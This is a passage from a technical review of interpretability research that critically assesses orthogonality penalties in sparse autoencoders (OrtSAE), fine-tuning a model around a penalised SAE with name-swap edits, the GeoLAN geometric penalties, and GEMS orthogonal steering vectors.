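If every product in the sum were zero, an SAE run on its own output would detect each feature without interference from the others. The theory of linear readouts also suggests penalising these products rather than the similarity between directions, since features with similar directions can still have accurate probes. The penalty cannot reach zero while the SAE also reads each feature's own value correctly, because there are more features than dimensions.

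Bi-orthogonality also depends less on the choice of coordinates. Whitening can change the cosine between two decoder directions, but every product Eᵢ·Dⱼ stays the same if the encoder is adjusted to match. In a test on Gemma-2-2B's output vectors, Muchane and colleagues found that their SAE learned meaningful features only after whitening. OrtSAE measures angles in the model's original coordinates, where unrelated concepts may not be orthogonal.

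There is little evidence that their penalty makes features easier to interpret. The researchers meant it to encourage features that combine cleanly, but they say they are unsure whether it does. When they removed it in a smaller experiment and inspected examples, they saw no obvious loss of interpretability. They kept it because it reduced the number of features that never fire. The formula may make the penalty too weak to do more. With 16,384 features and a typical product of 0.02, it adds only about 0.0000001 to the loss after its weight of 0.1 is applied.

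### Whether the dictionary is cleaner than the model

A penalty can produce a dictionary with little overlap even if the model's own features overlap. Suppose the true directions for "December" and "Christmas" are 60 degrees apart, like "airplane" and "sky" in the concept-whitening example, and an SAE replaces them with the closest orthogonal pair. The SAE can still perfectly reconstruct an input that contains only "December" by using 0.97 of the first direction and 0.26 of the second, but "Christmas" then appears weakly present. If it uses only the first direction, it loses about 7% of the feature's squared length. Extra active directions can therefore compensate for most of the distortion, so a small increase in reconstruction error does not show that the model's features are nearly orthogonal.

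The OrtSAE team later gave stronger reasons for caution in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026). They trained a BatchTopK SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. It explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the features. On real activations, SAEs whose directions were kept near their random starting points scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). OrtSAE's normal scores on these tests therefore cannot show that the model itself uses the directions OrtSAE finds.

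Some overlap between dictionary directions also reflects similar meanings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.42 between the similarity of two directions and the similarity of their descriptions.

Artificial data could show whether OrtSAE removes such meaningful overlap along with redundant copies, because researchers know the true features, but some of those features would have to overlap by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark uses random directions and pushes them further apart, so it already matches the assumption behind a penalty on overlap. They also did not train OrtSAE on it. The 20-concept hierarchy is closer to what is needed because it varies the overlap between siblings. If OrtSAE recovered siblings with a true similarity of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, their apparent orthogonality would be a product of the penalty.

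One check for real models is whether separate training runs learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed share some features but differ in many others. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, compared several methods on artificial data and found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions. Their method, which penalises similarity between two directions only when it exceeds a margin and both are active on the same input, recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. But those features had random, nearly orthogonal directions, so the correlation may not hold when true features overlap. Runs with the same penalty could also learn similar features because the penalty biases them in the same way.

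Changing the model's activations would be a more direct test. The word "elephant" always starts with E, so in ordinary text the "elephant" feature never appears without the "starts with E" feature, and reconstruction can't show that the model stores them separately. Researchers could subtract only the "elephant" direction that OrtSAE finds. If the model does store the two separately, it should no longer be able to identify the animal but should still be able to identify the word's first letter. If it loses both abilities, the penalty has probably divided a single feature in two. Researchers would also need to check that the SAE's encoder activates the direction on the right inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction that almost never fires.

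## Fine-tuning a language model around nearly orthogonal features

OrtSAE's penalty changes only the description of a model, not the model itself. Miller and colleagues placed a penalised SAE inside a language model, so that the later layers receive only the SAE's output, and then trained the model to work with it. The model has to use the dictionary's directions at that point, so if reducing their overlap harms its capability, the harm should show up in its answers.

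### Building the model around a dictionary

Miller and colleagues started with a trained SAE that has 65,536 directions for Gemma-2-2B, whose width is 2,304. They fine-tuned it to minimise

‖ĥ − h‖² / ‖h‖² + λ × (sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over pairs of directions)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on overlap. The four versions of the model use λ values of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to 1,024 directions drawn at random, so any given pair is included in about one step in 4,096. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one covers every pair in the sample and also pushes opposite directions towards right angles.

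Next they froze the dictionary so that its overlaps could not increase again, and inserted the SAE about halfway through the model's 26 layers. They trained the rest of the model, including the SAE's encoder, with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by learning a small correction to each weight matrix. The SAE allows 20 active features per token, so the earlier layers can pass information to the later ones only through those 20 features.

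Both steps used MetaMathQA, a collection of about 395,000 math problems with worked answers. Some of the problems are variations on those in the training set of GSM8K, a standard test of school-level word problems.

### A bound on side effects

Miller and colleagues also proved a bound that links overlap to the side effects of an edit. Let q be the mean squared overlap, the average of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all pairs of different directions. Someone adds δ to the value of one feature. Ideally, the model's output would change as if only that feature had changed. In their simplified model, the later layers read every feature along its own direction, so the edit also shifts the reading of feature i by δ(wᵢ·wⱼ), where j is the edited feature. Averaged over the choice of j, the squares of these unwanted shifts add up to

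δ²(m − 1)q

The k features that were already active disturb the readings in the same way and contribute kσ²(m − 1)q, where σ² is the variance of an active feature's value. A linear map A then turns the readings into a score for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Neither step can enlarge the errors by more than a fixed factor, which gives

average squared error in the output probabilities ≤ ½‖A‖²(m − 1)q(kσ² + δ²)

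where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. In words, the limit on spill-over rises in proportion to the mean squared overlap, and it also rises with the number of active features and the square of the edit's size.

The bound gives a reason to reduce overlap, but it is too loose to guarantee anything about the edits in the experiments. By the argument behind the Welch bound, (m − 1)q is at least m/d − 1, which is about 27.4 for this dictionary. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, so the bound is informative only if ‖A‖δ is below about 0.38. An edit that small could not double the odds of one word relative to another, let alone replace a name. The formula also assumes that active values average zero, but the SAE's values are never negative, so interference from several features can build up faster than the formula allows.

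They tried the bound on small artificial dictionaries of 12 directions in 8 dimensions, with mean squared overlaps of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855. The bound was up to ten times higher for the most crowded dictionary than for the least crowded, but they acknowledge that it was not tight.

### Swapping one name for another

Accuracy on GSM8K did not differ significantly between the four versions of the model. To test whether the penalty made features easier to edit, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that each represent a man's first name, such as Jerry or Mike. They wrote each name into 30 GSM8K problems and replaced its feature with each of the other 11, for a total of 3,960 interventions. Wherever the original name's feature appeared, they set it to zero and gave the new name's feature a value of 200.

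A successful edit replaces the old name with the new one and leaves the arithmetic unchanged. All four versions of the model dropped the old name almost every time. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gave 70.9% and 60.1%.) Accuracy after the swap was again similar at every penalty. The published answers to at least two of the 30 problems are wrong. For a problem about waiting for a train, the list gives 27, but the correct answer is 145 minutes. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of all four versions, so they should have little effect on the comparison.

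One edit shows how the model fits a new feature into its context. When the researchers replaced a man's name with a feature that fires on words such as "aquarium" and "aquafaba", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. An automatic description had labelled this feature as aquarium capacity or fish population size. That description fits the examples from school maths, but it would not have led a reader to expect Aquaman.

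The gain of 12.7 percentage points is probably real, but the 3,960 answers are weaker evidence than that many independent ones would be, because they come from only 30 problems and 12 names. The researchers also fine-tuned only one SAE at each penalty, so some of the difference could be variation between training runs. A smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, using an SAE with 14,336 directions and 180 test examples, supports the result. Stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest left the old name in place less often. Accuracy looked somewhat lower at the stricter penalties, but the test was too small to show whether the loss was real.

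The evidence on side effects is less consistent. Miller and colleagues used one measure of how much of an answer's wording survives an edit (ROUGE-L recall, where higher is better) and one of how much the pattern of active features changes (Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better). For names, the measures improved only at the strictest penalty, and at the two weaker ones they were mostly worse than with no penalty at all. They then repeated the test with five animals and five kinds of place:

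| λ | Wording kept, animals | Feature change, animals | Wording kept, places | Feature change, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

Every penalty helped with animals, but with places only one measure improved, and only at the strictest penalty. If side effects depended mainly on mean squared overlap, they should have fallen steadily as λ rose. Either some other difference between the versions also matters, or the measures are too noisy to reveal the trend.

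The penalty had no clear effect on how easy the features were to describe. In the test, another language model read a description of a feature and chose which of five text snippets the description matched. It chose correctly 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the differences between penalties were not significant.

### What the comparison leaves out

The experiments suggest that a penalised SAE did about as well as an unpenalised one on school mathematics. This is narrower than the conclusion in the first version of the paper, that "stricter orthogonality does not come at the cost of performance". GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so if the errors of two models that each solve around 60% of them were independent, their scores would have to differ by nearly four percentage points to rule out chance, and the experiments could have missed a smaller loss.

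The main comparison is also between models that all have the same bottleneck. Each one represents a token at that layer with 20 features from a fixed list, while the original Gemma-2-2B can use all 2,304 dimensions in any combination. Any harm from this restriction would also affect the version with λ = 0, so the comparison would not show it.

Preliminary experiments on Wikipedia text, reported in the first version of the paper, suggest that the bottleneck does cause harm. The model that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned with the same procedure predicted held-out text about as well as one fine-tuned without an SAE but, unlike that model, often generated text that was factually wrong. They blame the set-up as a whole and suggest that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the dictionary has directions. The errors therefore probably came from the SAE rather than the penalty, but they show that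 a maths test reveals little about what a model has lost.

With the strictest penalty, the SAE used about two thirds as many features as it did with no penalty, so the penalised model seems to have kept fewer concepts. The researchers suggest that directions with less overlap cover the space more efficiently, so the model needs fewer of them. But the drop also fits the argument against forced orthogonality, which implies that a model will give up features. School maths needs few concepts, so the lost features may have contributed nothing to a task this narrow, but on varied text some of them might have represented rare details.

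The model still relies on superposition. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap cannot fall below about 0.0205. Random directions would have a typical overlap of 0.0208, so even the strictest penalty could barely reduce overlap below that level. If the model used only half of the directions, the minimum would still be 0.020. A fully orthogonal dictionary could have at most 2,304 directions, which means discarding more than 96% of this one, and nobody has tested what that would do to the model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can tolerate the removal of excess overlap, a mild constraint that the argument in the first section gave little reason to fear.

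A stronger test would compare four models fine-tuned on the same varied text: one with no SAE, one with an unpenalised SAE, one with a penalised SAE and one with an SAE that has 2,304 orthogonal directions. The first two would show how much the bottleneck worsens performance, and the other two would show the further effect of reducing overlap between the SAE's features.

### Spreading activations evenly

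A designer can also constrain a model's geometry without inserting an SAE. In *GeoLAN*, Pan and Woodard (2026) trained existing language models on more web text, with two geometric penalties added to the ordinary training loss. They took the idea from the Kakeya problem in geometry, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction.

The first penalty acts on activation vectors scaled to length one. At each layer, it measures the variance of these vectors along a random direction u and averages

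(variance along u − 1/d)²

over 64 such directions. If the activations are spread equally in all directions, the variance along each one is 1/d and the penalty is zero. The second penalty acts on attention heads. A table of numbers records how much each position in the text draws on every other position, and its singular values show how many independent patterns the table contains. The penalty is (log d′ − H)², where H is the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to add up to one, and d′ is the width of the head. It discourages a head from using a single pattern for everything. The total loss adds 0.001 times the first penalty and 0.01 times the second, summed over all layers and heads.

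Neither penalty measures the overlap between feature directions, and the first, like whitening, would not change the angles between five equally common features arranged in a pentagon. Pan and Woodard argue in a theorem that a representation meeting their conditions splits into nearly orthogonal parts, each of which a linear probe can read. But their proof shows only that the parts do not intersect, and parts that do not intersect can still lie in almost the same direction. For the result about probes, they assume near-orthogonality.

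The first penalty also seems far too weak to do anything. Even if all the variance lay along a single direction, the penalty would be 2/(d(d + 2)), or about 0.0000001 for Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. After multiplying by 0.001 and summing over the layers, it adds less than a hundred-millionth to the loss. The second penalty seems too strong. The model has 1,024 attention heads, and if each missed its target entropy by 0.5, the penalty would add about 2.6, comparable to the language-modelling loss. Unless the code scales these terms differently from the published formulas, any effect of GeoLAN comes from changing attention.

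Pan and Woodard tested the method on four models with four random seeds each. They compared it with a baseline that had no extra penalty and a control that used weight decay. One of their geometric measures is the share of variance in the ten strongest directions, where a lower share means the variance is spread more evenly. The table gives this share at the final layer and the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

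| Model | Share in ten directions, control | Share in ten directions, GeoLAN | Change in MMLU against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.5% | 85.3% | +0.55 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.7% | 88.2% | +0.75 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.7% | 32.4% | +0.15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.8% | 97.6% | −0.80 points |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the geometric ones are tiny. A perfectly even spread in Llama-3-8B would put less than 1% of the variance in ten directions, so a fall from 32.7% to 32.4% leaves the activations almost as uneven as before. In the results tables, the improvement for this model, averaged over layers, has a p-value of 0.22 against the control and 0.027 against the baseline. The paper's text instead gives 0.027 for the comparison with the control and describes that improvement as significant.

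Measures closer to interpretability changed just as little. Pan and Woodard report that linear probes needed "a markedly reduced number of components" to recover concepts in Llama-3-8B, but the score behind this claim went from 503.8 to 504.2. The clearest result was that Gemma-3-12B preferred stereotyped sentences less often, 66.75% of the time instead of 67.4% (p = 0.0065 against the baseline, but 0.24 against the control). Fewer than ten of the more than 150 comparisons in the tables have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce several.

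The GeoLAN paper interprets the pattern across sizes as evidence that small models need superposition, mid-sized models benefit from a more even geometry and large models lose accuracy from it. That may be true, but the data are too weak to show it. The 1B model scores about 25% on MMLU with or without GeoLAN, the same as guessing on four-option questions, so its result can't show that the method preserves capability. The one definite drawback is that training ran 15% to 20% slower.

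### Orthogonal steering vectors

Steering a model in several ways at once may only require making the steering vectors orthogonal, without changing the model's features. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) makes the vectors orthogonal while the model is running, without any training. Each steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two prompts, one neutral and one that expresses an attitude such as empathy.

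Vectors made this way often overlap heavily. In Qwen3.5-4B, those for empathy, accountability and minimalism had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.87, so adding them mostly reinforces what they share. Vectors with negative similarity partly cancel when added. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents another training-free method, reports similarities from −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" to 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic", so simple addition can weaken some attributes and exaggerate others.

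GEMS uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which processes the vectors in order and removes from each one whatever it shares with those before it:

e₁ = v₁, and then e₂ = v₂ − (v₂·e₁)e₁, and so on

It scales each result back to length one. It also removes any component along u, the direction of the attention block's current output. Finally, it replaces that output with a vector of the same length in the direction

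w₀u + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃

where the squares of the four weights add up to 1. With the strengths that Deng used for the three attitudes, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, w₀ is 0.989, so the output turns by less than 9 degrees. GEMS does this in 12 consecutive layers, most strongly in the middle ones.

Deng tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time. The accuracy figures come from 50 GSM8K problems. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

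| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92% | 14.82 |
| Full GEMS | 98% | 15.15 |
| Without orthogonality | 92% | 15.49 |
| Steering the whole layer instead of attention | 4% | not reported |
| Simple addition of the three vectors | 4% | 25,173 |

The model avoids collapse because steering keeps the length of the activations fixed and changes only the attention output, not because the vectors are orthogonal. Without orthogonality, the model still solved 46 of the 50 problems, as many as with no steering. It solved 49 with orthogonality, but that difference could easily be chance. Steering the whole layer ruined the model even though the vectors were orthogonal.

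Orthogonality helps keep the three attitudes distinct. Two layers after the last edit, the activations had moved by 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30 along e₁, e₂ and e₃. With the unmodified vectors, they moved by 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27, so the first attitude dominated. Most of this difference comes from overlaps between the unmodified vectors. Given the similarities measured at layer 14, those vectors contribute 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.84 + 0.04 × 0.78, or 0.218, along the first direction. This is 1.8 times the intended 0.12, which matches the ratio between the measured movements of 1.31 and 0.72.

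The procedure separates the vectors by changing what they represent. Once GEMS removes everything that the accountability vector shares with empathy, the remaining vector has a length of only 0.54 before rescaling. The vector that GEMS adds for accountability therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the original, and the one for minimalism has a similarity of about 0.52. Processing the attitudes in a different order would give different vectors. If accountability does involve some empathy, GEMS adds the shared part only once, as part of whichever attitude it processes first.

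The altered vectors still affected the model's choice of words. In two scenarios with three attitudes each, Deng identified the words that each attitude promoted by itself and checked whether they remained more likely when all three were active. Five of the six sets of words became more likely on 70% to 88% of prompts, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors of the same strength. The sixth set, for empathy, became more likely on 58% of prompts, which was not significantly better than chance.

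GEMS adds less than 0.05% to the computation in each layer it changes, and switching it off restores the original model. But making three steering vectors orthogonal to one another does not make them orthogonal to the thousands of other features in the model. Steering towards empathy can still change the reading of any feature whose probe overlaps with that vector, and none of these tests measured how often this happened.
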